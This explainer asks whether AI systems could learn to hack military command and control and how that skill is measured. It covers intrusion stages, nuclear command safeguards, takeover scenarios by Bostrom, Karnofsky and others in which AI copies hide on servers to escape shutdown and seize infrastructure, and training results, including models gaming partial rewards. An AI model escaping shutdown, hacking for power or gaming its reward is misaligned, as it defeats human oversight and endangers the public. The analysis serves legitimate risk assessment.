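# Could an AI system learn to hack military command and control computers, and how would that ability be assessed?

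## What are military command and control computers, and what counts as hacking them?

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and computers through which military commanders receive information and direct forces. A modern force relies on computers to gather reports from radars, satellites, ships and aircraft, organize them for commanders, and send orders to units. Someone who broke into those computers might learn what a commander knows, cut the commander off from the troops, or deceive either. Whether an AI system could learn to do this depends partly on its skill and partly on the target, since military computers range from a supply clerk's desktop to a missile-warning system.

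Most of the public detail concerns the United States, where Congress's auditors and researchers publish their work. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) explains that Congress has mostly looked at command and control in terms of authority, meaning who may command which forces, and technology, meaning the sensors that collect data, the computers that process it and the links that carry decisions to forces around the world. A hacker can break into the technology, but controlling a machine does not automatically bring control of the forces that use it, because authority rests on law and, in practice, on whether the people who receive an order accept it as genuine.

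### One order, from sensor to unit

In a scenario from Stars and Stripes (2025), a newspaper that covers the US armed forces, ships or jets detect a target and ground forces strike it. In a more detailed version, a Navy ship might detect an enemy missile launcher on a coast and send a report to an operations centre. The report arrives alongside many others, from different systems and on different screens. Analysts then retype the relevant parts into another system, partly because the data may be classified at different levels or come in incompatible formats. *Defense Command and Control*, an April 2025 report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, calls this "swivel chair" analysis. The commander ranks the launcher against other possible targets and picks a weapon. An order goes over a communications link to an artillery unit on land, which fires.

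All this can be slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) notes that, under US doctrine, commanders plan air operations 72 to 96 hours ahead, while defence officials argue that future wars may leave them hours, minutes or even seconds. The Department of Defense therefore wants to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies, and requested over $1.4 billion for this effort in its 2025 budget. Because the effort is, as GAO stresses, a concept guiding many separate purchases, there is no single "command and control computer" to hack. GAO also stresses that the department still lacks a framework for tracking these purchases.

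The hand-copying is inefficient, as GAO says, but it probably also has some security value. A person looks at the data as it passes from one system to the next, and an intruder in the first system gets no automatic path into the second. A better-connected force would lose some of these barriers, and how much that matters will depend on what replaces them. GAO describes one possible replacement, "zero trust", a strategy of verifying every person and device that asks for access, including those already inside the network.

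### Four kinds of target

Office and logistics networks handle personnel records, supplies, maintenance and everyday administration, much like a large company's networks. An intruder there could learn a good deal about a force's readiness or delay its fuel and spare parts, but could not direct troops.

Classified command networks carry intelligence, plans and orders. The operations centre in the example above runs on them, and most people think of these networks when they imagine someone hacking command and control.

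A weapon system, such as an aircraft, ship or missile battery, is a weapon together with the computers, sensors and links it needs to work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that computers enable nearly every function of these systems, from keeping a pilot's oxygen supply stable to intercepting incoming missiles. Many of the systems run commercial or open-source software and inherit its flaws. Testers found major weaknesses in most of the systems then under development. Weapon systems also depend on other computers for navigation and orders, so an attacker can sometimes disrupt a weapon's mission without hacking the weapon itself.

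Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the part of command and control that warns of nuclear attack and carries nuclear orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They include warning radars, infrared satellites that watch for missile launches, hardened communications satellites, and aircraft that can serve as command posts or relay orders to submarines. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that sustaining and modernising these systems would cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. The number of computers that matter may be higher than 250. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, points to a "staggering" number of other military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise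 or could connect to it. He thinks the boundary between nuclear and other military systems is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states.

These categories overlap in practice. GAO found that logistics and personnel systems sometimes connect to the same networks as weapon systems. It also found that some weapons with no network connection of their own plug into other equipment, such as electrical systems, that may be connected to the public internet. Many of the officials GAO interviewed thought that sharing networks with less protected systems put the weapons at risk.

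The usual defence is to use a closed network, which is kept apart from the public internet. "Air-gapped" is a stricter term. A glossary from CISA (2020), the US civilian cyber-defence agency, defines it as having no physical connection between the two, with data crossing only by hand, under human control. People still have to bring in software updates, maps and reports, however, and GAO warns that USB devices and compact discs could give an attacker a way in, as has happened on real networks. Separation from the internet also does not separate the machines inside a closed network from one another, so an intruder who gets into a large network with thousands of users may be able to move between many machines.

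The Department of Defense's ranking of attackers gives some idea of how much protection varies. In the version that GAO reproduces, an attacker with "limited" ability can use publicly available tools against easily accessible, unencrypted networks. A "moderate" one can get into more isolated networks. Only the description of "advanced" attackers mentions access to high-value networks. These attackers run long operations, combine several sources of intelligence and may study a particular target in detail. A report that an AI "hacked a military computer" could therefore describe something a hobbyist could do or something few governments could manage.

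### The stages of an intrusion

CISA's online glossary, *Explore Terms*, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a system or its information, or to compromise the system's integrity. An enemy can also harm command and control without hacking in this sense, for example by jamming a radio link or shooting down a satellite. Shanahan worries about faked audio or video of leaders making statements in a crisis, which might mislead a commander without anyone breaking into a military computer.

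An intrusion usually begins with a search for a vulnerability, a flaw that could let someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. Attackers most prize zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to those who could fix them, but they often succeed without one. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can learn from the announcement where the flaw was and use it against anyone who has not yet installed the fix. GAO gives the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. A fix for a flaw in a widely used web application came out in March 2017, but Equifax had still not installed it in mid-May, when attackers used the flaw to expose the personal data of more than 145 million people.

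The attacker then needs an exploit, which is a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. A researcher can identify a flaw without ever finding a reliable way to use it, and an exploit that works on one version of a program may fail on the next.

An attacker can use an exploit, or perhaps just a stolen password, to try for initial access, which means getting into a first machine on a network. That machine is rarely the one the attacker cares about, so the attacker then moves from one machine to another, gaining wider permissions along the way. In the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, which GAO also recounts, the payment system had no direct connection to the internet. The attackers entered through a heating and refrigeration subcontractor, reached the payment system because it shared a network with other systems, and took data on 41 million customers.

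In the last stage, the attacker causes the intended effect, such as copying files or stopping a service. An attacker may wait months for a useful moment, and in a war the timing could matter as much as the access. If the target is a weapon or a warning system, the attacker also needs knowledge beyond general hacking skill, such as how the equipment behaves and what its operators would notice.

Real intrusions skip or repeat stages, and security specialists define the stages in several ways. Defenders try to interrupt an intrusion at every stage, using layers of controls as well as logs that might show unusual activity. To test those defences, an organisation can hire or set up a red team, a group authorised to attack a system. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the group as one that imitates what a potential adversary could do and shows the defenders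 the effects a successful attack would have.

### A scale of outcomes

"Hacked" can describe very different results. The table sets out five, using the strike on the missile launcher as the example.

| Outcome | What the attacker has achieved | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Knows of a vulnerability, but may never have entered the system | Discovers a weakness in the software that displays the ship's reports |
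| Reading data | Sees information that the owner meant to keep secret | Learns that the ship has spotted the launcher |
| Disrupting service | Stops or slows a system that people need | Delays the ship's report until the launcher has moved |
| Feeding false information | Alters data that people or machines trust | Makes the launcher appear ten kilometres from its real position |
| Issuing an order that forces obey | Gets a unit to act on a command that no commander gave | Has the artillery crew fire at a target of the attacker's choosing |

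The middle rows of the table correspond to the three categories security specialists use. Reading data is a loss of confidentiality, disruption is a loss of availability, and false information is a loss of integrity. The rows run roughly from least to most control over the force. This order doesn't exactly match difficulty, because an attacker can sometimes knock out a service without being able to read anything on it. Less control also doesn't always mean less harm. Cortino and Murphy explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that nuclear deterrence rests on a credible guarantee that US forces can strike under any circumstances. An enemy who could silence the communications but do nothing else would weaken that guarantee.

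An intruder who succeeds in one row may still fail in the next. Suppose, for example, that an intruder could insert false missile tracks into the data from one American nuclear warning radar. According to the Congressional Research Service, the system that assesses attacks draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. The satellites would show no launches, so to make the false attack convincing, the intruder would also have to corrupt a second source, with different equipment and presumably different flaws.

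Even a convincing false warning is not a launch order, because only the President can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a warning would lead to an emergency conference between the President and the Secretary of Defense, and advisers would have to transmit the order if the President decided to act. Congress also declared, in a policy statement in its 2025 defence act, that AI should not compromise the checks that validate messages from command authorities, or the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a presidential decision. An intruder who wanted to forge a launch order would have to get past those checks and people, and controlling a radar's data would not help with either.

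However, an intruder might not need to forge an order, because a false warning could lead the President to give a real one. Shanahan notes that in some scenarios leaders would have only minutes to decide, and that people under extreme stress tend to trust machines too much. The second set of sensors is the main protection against that outcome, but outsiders cannot check how well it would withstand a capable attacker. Congress does not seem to have taken that protection for granted. In its 2022 defence act, it ordered an independent review of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the warning system, in part to prevent cyber-related risks that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use.

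### AI models and AI agents

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data, not from rules written by a programmer. The models relevant to hacking take in and produce text, including computer code. A model alone can explain a vulnerability or draft a program, but someone else has to run the program. An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line, that it uses over many steps towards a goal. It issues a command, reads the result and uses it to choose the next command. An intrusion proceeds in much the same way, as a long series of attempts in which each attempt depends on earlier results, so testing an agent is closer to real hacking than testing a model that only answers questions.

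Evidence on AI and hacking can concern a model's capability, meaning what it can do when someone directs it to, or its propensity, meaning what it tends to do without being asked. Analysts of human attackers draw a similar distinction. GAO breaks a threat down into intent and capabilities, and weighs it together with the target's vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack. With an AI, the intent can come from someone else, so a model that never attacked anything on its own initiative would still be a formidable weapon if it had the skill and a government directed it against a rival's networks. Good behaviour in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence about capability, because a model that has never broken into a network may be unable to do so or may never have been told to.

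## Why is hacking thought to be a strategic skill for an AI?

One of the best-known arguments that hacking would make an AI powerful comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) wanted to describe what an AI far more intelligent than people could do. He thought intelligence scores would be little help, because even if we learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, we would still have no idea what it could do. He therefore listed six strategically important tasks: improving its own intelligence, planning, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and doing economically productive work. He calls the ability to sufficiently excel at one of these a "superpower".

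*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, explains that Bostrom counts a skill as super only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that was just better than the best human hacker would fall well short.

Bostrom gives four uses for hacking. An AI could take over computing power across the internet, escape from a computer where its developers had isolated it, steal money, or hijack "infrastructure, military robots, etc." Only the last directly concerns armed forces, and Bostrom does not explain there how an AI would do it.

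In Bostrom's takeover scenario, hacking matters mostly in the early stages. The AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, and finally acts openly. During the secret phase, it might hack its way out of confinement or take control of robotic equipment and automated laboratories. Once it acts openly, it could break into human weapon systems, but Bostrom thinks this may be "unnecessarily slow" compared with building its own machinery. He also retells a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, in which an AI designs a new technology, orders the ingredients by email, and uses payment, blackmail or deception to get one person to combine them. That AI would not need to hack anything if it started with internet access.

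Hacking therefore matters in Bostrom's account, but other routes could replace it. He also asks readers not to fixate on the details of any scenario, because a superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any human could. That may well be true, but it makes the overall claim very hard to test, since ruling out one route would not count against the conclusion. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist quoted in the reading-group guide, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. He suggests that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. His doubt is less damaging to an argument about hacking, because hacking is a specific mechanism that people can study before a superintelligence exists.

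### A case without superintelligence

In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, a summary of his own book chapter, Sotala (2018) suggests looking for "crucial capabilities", abilities that would let an AI do major damage even if it were unimpressive at everything else. His examples are social manipulation, biological warfare and cyberwarfare. He does not name a level of skill at which an AI becomes dangerous, because that level depends on how good the world's defences are. He also notes that a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war using ordinary human intelligence. This example shows how much a person's position can matter, but not whether an AI could hack its way into such a position.

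Sotala also distinguishes two levels of success. The higher is Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for complete world domination. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning serious damage on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. Hacking could plausibly help an attacker gain a major strategic advantage without bringing it close to a decisive one.

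In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky emphasizes how many copies of an AI could run at once. He imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but nothing more. Developing such a system would take far more computing power than running it, so the developer could use the same hardware to run many copies. In his example, development takes about 10³⁰ operations and one copy uses about 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for development could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (roughly 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year each. By his count, that many copies would be over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

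The inputs are assumptions based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, and the total shrinks if each copy needs more computing power to do good work. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, that leaves three million tireless workers who could hack.

In Karnofsky's account, copies of an AI might exploit security holes to run secretly on a company's servers, which would help them escape shutdown. Later, they might infiltrate computers around the world so thoroughly that they could disable or control most other people's equipment. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the AIs cooperate to overthrow humanity, and asks only whether they could succeed. Other posts cover why they would try.

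### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for hacking as a strategic skill runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI can learn to hack from software alone, without laboratories, factories or rare materials.
2. Once one AI has the skill, someone can copy it and run many copies in parallel.
3. Hacking yields money, computing power, information and control over machines.
4. These things are useful for almost any goal.
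5. Armed forces depend on computers that an attacker could hack.

If all five hold, a sufficiently skilled AI could become powerful or make its owner powerful, and military computers would be among its targets.

Training and testing can largely settle whether an AI can learn to hack from software alone. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, think computer networks suit a machine well because network traffic follows well-specified rules and arrives already labelled, while a robot has to make sense of a confusing physical scene. This seems right for ordinary networks, but it is less clear for a missile battery, because an outsider cannot easily get its equipment, or a record of how its crew behaves, to practise on.

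A program can be copied, but it is uncertain how much the copies would add. Ten thousand copies can examine ten thousand programs for flaws, but they help much less against a single closed network that none of them can reach. They would probably also share the same blind spots. Dubber and Lazar stress a different benefit. Software needs no fuel, ammunition or maintenance, so they argue that a runaway hacking agent would not stop for lack of supplies or repairs, as a runaway military vehicle would. They concede that spreading one large model across scattered machines would slow it down and strain the connections between those machines.

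Hackers have gained money, information and control over important physical equipment. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that North Korea has taken billions through intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. Information theft is at least as well documented, and includes the theft of data on tens of millions of people from Equifax and Target. There are fewer examples of attackers gaining control over physical equipment. The best known is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. The paper treats it as the work of highly skilled operatives or a state.

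The claim that these gains serve almost any goal is mostly conceptual. Omohundro (2008) makes the stronger claim that AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The premise doesn't depend on this tendency, because money and computing power can be useful to an AI that never seeks them. An AI's propensity to seek them matters mainly if the AI acts alone.

The results of the US Department of Defense's own weapons tests, which GAO reviewed, are solid public evidence that armed forces depend on flawed computers. But a foreign attacker could not always reach the flaws that testers find with the owner's permission, and the argument that hacking is a strategic skill depends on the attacker being able to reach them.

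Even if all five premises are true, they show only that an attacker could control machines, which does not quite establish the conclusion about power over people and armies. The argument also needs the premise that taking over or wrecking an enemy's computers gives an attacker real influence over what the enemy's forces do. This gap is the argument's weakest point, and how serious it is depends on who is attacking.

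### Who would be attacking?

An AI acting on its own would start with no territory or legal standing, and it would have to earn or steal the use of every computer it ran on. Hendrycks and colleagues think a sufficiently advanced AI could imitate North Korea by stealing money to fund more ambitious projects, while keeping copies of itself in scattered data centres. They describe existing attempts such as ChaosGPT, an AI agent that someone instructed to cause harm, as impotent. This version of the argument requires an AI with hacking skill, the propensity to use it against people, and enough secrecy to avoid a coordinated shutdown. These conditions are demanding, but they don't include a human who wants the attack to happen.

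A state needs much less from its AI, because it already has motives, intelligence agencies and human hackers, and may already have footholds inside a rival's networks. The AI only has to add skill. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of advantage that an AI-based "superweapon" could bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, while a "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and could give one state complete control. They class a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure as subnuclear, so in their view the victim would keep its nuclear deterrent.

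Dubber and Lazar explain that states might want hacking agents that work without supervision because the ability to cut off electricity, fuel or water would let them coerce others. This ability is cheap enough to attract smaller powers that can't afford a nuclear arsenal. A state might even use an agent as a "cyber dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the country's leaders or cuts the country off from cyberspace. Dubber and Lazar fear that competition would push states to field these agents before testing them fully. A state could then lose control of its agent, which would act on its own with abilities designed for military attack.

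Dubber and Lazar cite WannaCry and NotPetya as evidence that autonomous software can do indiscriminate damage without human supervision, even if it is brittle and an enemy is trying to confuse it. These two programs spread themselves around the world in 2017 and caused more than $14 billion in damage, although neither could adapt to what it encountered. They are much weaker evidence that such software could successfully attack command and control, where an attacker usually wants a particular effect at a particular moment and a clumsy attempt would warn the defenders.

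When Dubber and Lazar wrote in mid-2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. They thought such agents were weakest at the last stage of an intrusion, when the agent has to decide for itself how to achieve its objective. AI agents improve quickly, so that judgement needs checking against newer tests. But an attack on military command would demand the most specialised knowledge at this last stage, so the stage may remain difficult for longer than it does in attacks on other targets.

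They have civilian targets in mind. They use "command and control" as security specialists commonly do, to mean the channel through which an attacker directs machines he has already broken into. If coercion works by threatening the services civilians depend on, a government might well aim its AI at power stations before an enemy's headquarters. In an actual war, those priorities could easily reverse.

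AI appeals to small groups because it could replace expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it could let terrorists carry out attacks on infrastructure that today require a state or highly skilled operatives. They point out that infrastructure operators often leave known flaws unfixed for years because they cannot interrupt the service or the software's developer has gone out of business. Dubber and Lazar add that a small group might not have to build anything. A group called the Shadow Brokers once released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and the tools spread quickly among criminals and others. A military hacking agent could leak similarly, or a government might give one to a proxy to hide its own role.

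A small group, though, looks like the least likely of these attackers to succeed against military command. The attackers the Pentagon calls "advanced" draw on several sources of intelligence, and an AI model wouldn't give a small group spies. It would probably help the group much more against a poorly maintained logistics network than against a classified one.

### Computers and soldiers

Taking over a computer does not make soldiers obey. An artillery crew that receives a strange order can ask for confirmation or refuse, and a forged nuclear launch order would face even more checks. Bostrom and Karnofsky both write about taking control of weapons, which is easily confused with taking control of an army.

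An attacker may not need anyone to obey forged orders. Leaving an enemy's forces unable to communicate would already be a large advantage in a war, and so would deceiving the commanders who give the genuine orders.

A longer-term reply is that fewer people may stand between a computer and a weapon in future, and a robot carries out an order without checking whether it makes sense. In the Cold Takes post, Karnofsky expects that AIs may come to operate military drones and aircraft routinely. Hendrycks and colleagues regard careful use of AI in command and control as increasingly essential to military strength, but warn that a series of individually sensible decisions could leave people without effective control.

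For now, the objection seems to be a strong reason to doubt that hacking could give someone command of an army, but a weak reason to doubt that it could stop an army from fighting well. Whether it stays strong will depend partly on how much armed forces automate, which governments can still decide.

### Easier routes to power

A capable AI might find hacking a waste of effort. It could earn money legally and hire people, or persuade them to help for free. Sotala describes routes that take even less effort. A company might release its AI or put it in charge of the business because competitors are doing the same. Or the AI might officially only give advice, but be so reliable that no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. If a government had put an AI in charge of military planning, the AI would not need to break into the planning computers.

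The usual answer is that hacking, persuasion and money support one another. Stolen money can pay accomplices, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could use private communications for blackmail. A bribed insider might be able to carry something across an air gap that a remote attacker could not cross. These examples show that hacking would be useful alongside persuasion and money, but not that it would be necessary. An AI with poor hacking skills could still be dangerous if it were very good at persuading people, which complicates any assessment of the danger.

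The objection is weaker for states and small groups, which are usually trying to defeat a particular opponent. A government that wants to disable an enemy's radar can't normally buy the enemy's cooperation or persuade its commanders to help.

### Rivals with the same skill

Hacking skill is most valuable to an actor whose opponents lack it. Bostrom says more generally that an agent's power to shape the future depends on how its abilities compare with those of its opponents. If two states have equally good AI hackers, each can also use them to find and fix flaws in its own systems, and neither may gain very much. Unlike a tank, an exploit can also be made useless overnight by a single software fix. In headings on the character of cyber conflict, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) states that "superiority is fleeting" and that capabilities are transitory, with effects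 that are hard to predict.

But two states with equal skill could both be badly exposed. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that an attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while the defender of an old and complicated system has to deal with every flaw. A brief lead might also be enough if it coincided with a war.

Rivalry could make an attack more likely. Sotala imagines two AIs that could each achieve a decisive advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one waits, the greater the chance that the other moves first, so each has a reason to act early even if it is unlikely to succeed. Similar reasoning could apply to two governments that have each found a way into the other's networks and expect it to be closed soon.

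Another reply, from Karnofsky, is that a balance of power among AIs would not protect people if the AIs sided with one another. He assumes they would coordinate. If many AIs compete instead, it may be harder for any one of them to dominate.

### Retaliation

A successful attack might start a war without giving the attacker control of anything. A country whose electricity had just failed would still have its army and perhaps nuclear weapons, and the attacker could not be sure whether it would give in or fight. Rivals might also act before any attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give a competitor dominance, first through covert cyberattacks and possibly later through strikes on data centres. Similarly, one commenter on the reading-group guide argues that if a single AI came to dominate share trading, the world would close the stock markets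 and go back to signing papers in person rather than tolerate this.

Rid argued in 2012 that cyberwar will never occur, which is an older and more general form of this scepticism. Carayannis (2023) claims that militarised general AI would prove Rid wrong, but this is a forecast that does not rest on any observed case, so it does little to settle whether he was right.

Governments can retaliate only if they know whom to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think attacks that use AI may be harder to trace, which could tempt an attacker who expects to stay hidden. An AI acting on its own would have no cities for a government to threaten, although it would still need data centres and electricity. The fear of retaliation also may not restrain a group that wants to cause destruction and has no interest in ruling anyone.

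These replies weaken the idea that retaliation would keep everyone safe, but they do little to show that hacking brings control. A different danger is that a government may blame the wrong country if it cannot tell who attacked it. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such uncertainty could lead to escalation between great powers. An AI, or a small group using one, could then help start a major war without commanding forces on either side.

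## How does an AI system learn to hack?

An AI model learns to hack much as it learns to write ordinary software. Its developer trains it to predict text, has it attempt tasks and reinforces what works, and then connects it to tools. The model can therefore learn about a system from text about it and from practice. Both are scarce for classified military systems, so the model's ability to hack them would depend heavily on how well its skills transfer from other systems.

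### Learning from text

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next small piece of text in an enormous collection, and the training process slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each error. Predicting computer code well requires some grasp of what the code does. The collection usually also contains a lot of writing about security, such as notices of past vulnerabilities and write-ups by people who have solved hacking puzzles.

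After pretraining, a model may know about a flaw and still be bad at using it. Microsoft AI (2026), describing how it built one of its models, explains that pretraining provides broad knowledge but does not specify how the model should solve long tasks or how much computation it should spend on them.

An AI system can also seem skilled at hacking when it is only remembering attacks it has read about. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe tests of a model that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, announced in April 2026. When they asked it to exploit known flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, it sometimes referred to walkthroughs that other people had published. They therefore put more weight on zero-days, which are previously unknown flaws, because the model cannot have read about them.

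A developer can next train the model to imitate recordings of successful hacking. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, did this with a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The model had to gain full control of a Linux computer from an ordinary user's account, a middle stage of many intrusions. A larger model supplied 2,000 recordings, which worked best when it had to find the solution itself and the recordings kept its full reasoning. Showing the larger model the solution beforehand made the small model perform worse, perhaps because the recordings then didn't show how to explore or recover from a mistake. After this training, the small model succeeded in 79.2% of runs on 12 separate test scenarios, up from 40.8%.

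### Learning from practice

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times and a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed. In a simplified example, a practice program guards a secret word. The model makes eight attempts to obtain the word, and the scoring program gives 1 point to any attempt that ends with the right word and 0 to the rest. If one attempt succeeds, the average score is 1/8, or 0.125, so the successful attempt scored 0.875 above average and each of the others scored 0.125 below it. The training software then makes the choices in the successful attempt more likely and the choices in the others slightly less likely. It repeats this for thousands of different practice programs.

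The score does not depend on how the model found the word, so the model can discover methods its developer never thought of. But if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. This is the main reason to start with imitation or easy tasks.

*Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) used a very similar method. The researchers trained a model on code-breaking puzzles in the capture-the-flag (CTF) format, in which the player solves a self-contained hacking exercise by recovering a hidden string of text. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of four puzzles. Harder puzzles disrupted the training because the model almost never solved them, so the researchers kept only the easy ones.

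Hacking suits reinforcement learning because a program can check many of the results. In the experiment by Normann and colleagues, the model succeeded if it could produce a random secret stored in a file that only the machine's administrator could read. Training with this check raised success on the 12 test scenarios from 79.2% to 93.3% and cost about $121 in total.

Flaws in how a program handles memory are also easy to confirm, because standard tools detect when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. There is no equivalent test for an essay on military strategy. Carlini and colleagues say they concentrated on memory flaws partly because they are easy to confirm. When they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 reports of flaws found by an earlier model, every one turned out to be real.

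The supply of practice tasks is a bigger obstacle. Lbath, Suri and colleagues argue in *CyberForge* (2026) that it is the main constraint on training security agents, since people discover and publish real vulnerabilities only so fast. They got around this by having AI agents plant 1,034 flaws in 80 real software projects. Each altered program still had to pass its ordinary tests, and a demonstration of the flaw had to work on the altered version but fail on the original. Others have converted old contest puzzles into practice environments, or had a model simulate a computer's replies instead of using a real computer. *CyberForge* trained models to repair flaws rather than attack them, but a similar supply of planted flaws could presumably train an attacker.

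A model learns whatever earns points, which may differ from what its developer wanted. Muzsai and colleagues gave 1.0 for the right answer, but also 0.5 for code that ran without errors, 0.2 for a correctly written request to a tool and 0.1 for a properly formatted answer. A failed attempt could earn up to 0.8. In early experiments the models tended to settle for these easier points, and the researchers had to add penalties for inventing answers. When Normann and colleagues added a bonus for finishing in fewer rounds, agents often tried familiar exploits before looking for evidence that they would work. Success on new practice machines peaked at 90%, then fell to 75% as training continued, although success on the training machines stayed high.

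The checks also leave out much of what an attack on command and control would require. A program can confirm that an agent read a secret file, but it cannot easily confirm that a commander would believe a false report or that an experienced operator would overlook an intruder for three months. A developer could have people judge these things, but people are slow and expensive, and few know how a particular headquarters works.

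### Tools and time

After training, an agent's performance can still depend heavily on its tools and how long it may work. Muzsai and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model solved 32% of their puzzles within eight tries when it could only write text, and 92% when it could also run programs. It could write twice as much in the second case, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. In the Linux experiment, the model DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds of commands and replies, and in 92.5% within 60.

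An attacker can also run many copies of a model. Carlini and colleagues assign each copy of Mythos Preview a different file in the software, starting with the files most likely to contain a flaw. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. An attacker gets fewer chances on a live network, because the defenders may notice the first failed attempt.

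### The Firefox comparison

Anthropic compared Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits with that of its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control another 29 times.

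Anthropic describes the test's design in the model's system card, a document on its testing before release. Anthropic gave the model crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, sorted into 50 categories, and ran five trials from each category, 250 in all. To earn full marks, the model had to run its own code and copy a secret to another folder. Mythos Preview probably succeeded fully in about 72% of trials, assuming the 181 successes come from one set of 250.

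Nearly all of these 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, whichever category the model started from. When Anthropic repeated the test without those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

The target was also easier to attack than a real browser because it lacked several layers of defence, including the sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after taking over part of the browser. Anthropic had said that the earlier exploits by Opus 4.6 were crude and that Firefox's full defences would have stopped them. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview also wrote an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox by combining four vulnerabilities, but they give no success rate for that kind of task. The Firefox test is good evidence of a large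 improvement in one difficult step, but it does not measure how often the model could break into an ordinary person's computer.

### Did the skill arise by itself?

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" Mythos Preview to have these abilities, and call them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They argue that the same improvements that make a model better at fixing flaws also make it better at exploiting them. This is plausible, since both jobs require working out exactly what a program does when it receives strange input.

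General improvements could also produce a jump as sudden as the one on Firefox. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed in about 1% of attempts (0.8²⁰), while one that gets each step right 98% of the time would succeed in about 67%. A real agent can often retry a step, so these numbers only illustrate how a steady improvement can look like a new ability.

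The model's other scores fit this account. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds an unusually large jump on an index that combines many AI tests. If Anthropic had added only hacking training, most of the improvement would probably have been in hacking. Training can also have wide effects. In *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning on a mixture of security, mathematics and instruction-following examples raised scores on two security tests by 5.8 and 9.7 percentage points, but raised scores on two tests of general question answering by 36.1 and 45.1 points.

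*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), an essay on the website beren.io, disagrees. Its author suspects, without offering inside information, that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning aimed at hacking, and that this training explains most of the improvement. However, skill at ordinary programming doesn't always bring skill at hacking. *CyberGym* (2025), a test built on real vulnerabilities, evaluated several smaller models specialised in software engineering. They did well on a standard programming test, but none succeeded on more than 2% of the security tasks.

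According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, sceptics have pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is on par with Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests. This doesn't show whether the models' hacking ability came from general improvements or from training on security tasks, since both companies could have taken either approach.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "explicitly" means. A company could train a model to find and fix crashes and count this as programming, even though it also teaches the model much of what an exploit writer needs. The clearest test would be to train the same model twice, once with security-related tasks and once without any, and compare the results. Only the developer could run that test, and it would be very expensive. Outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's first-hand statement, which seems compatible with the model having had a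 good deal of indirect practice.

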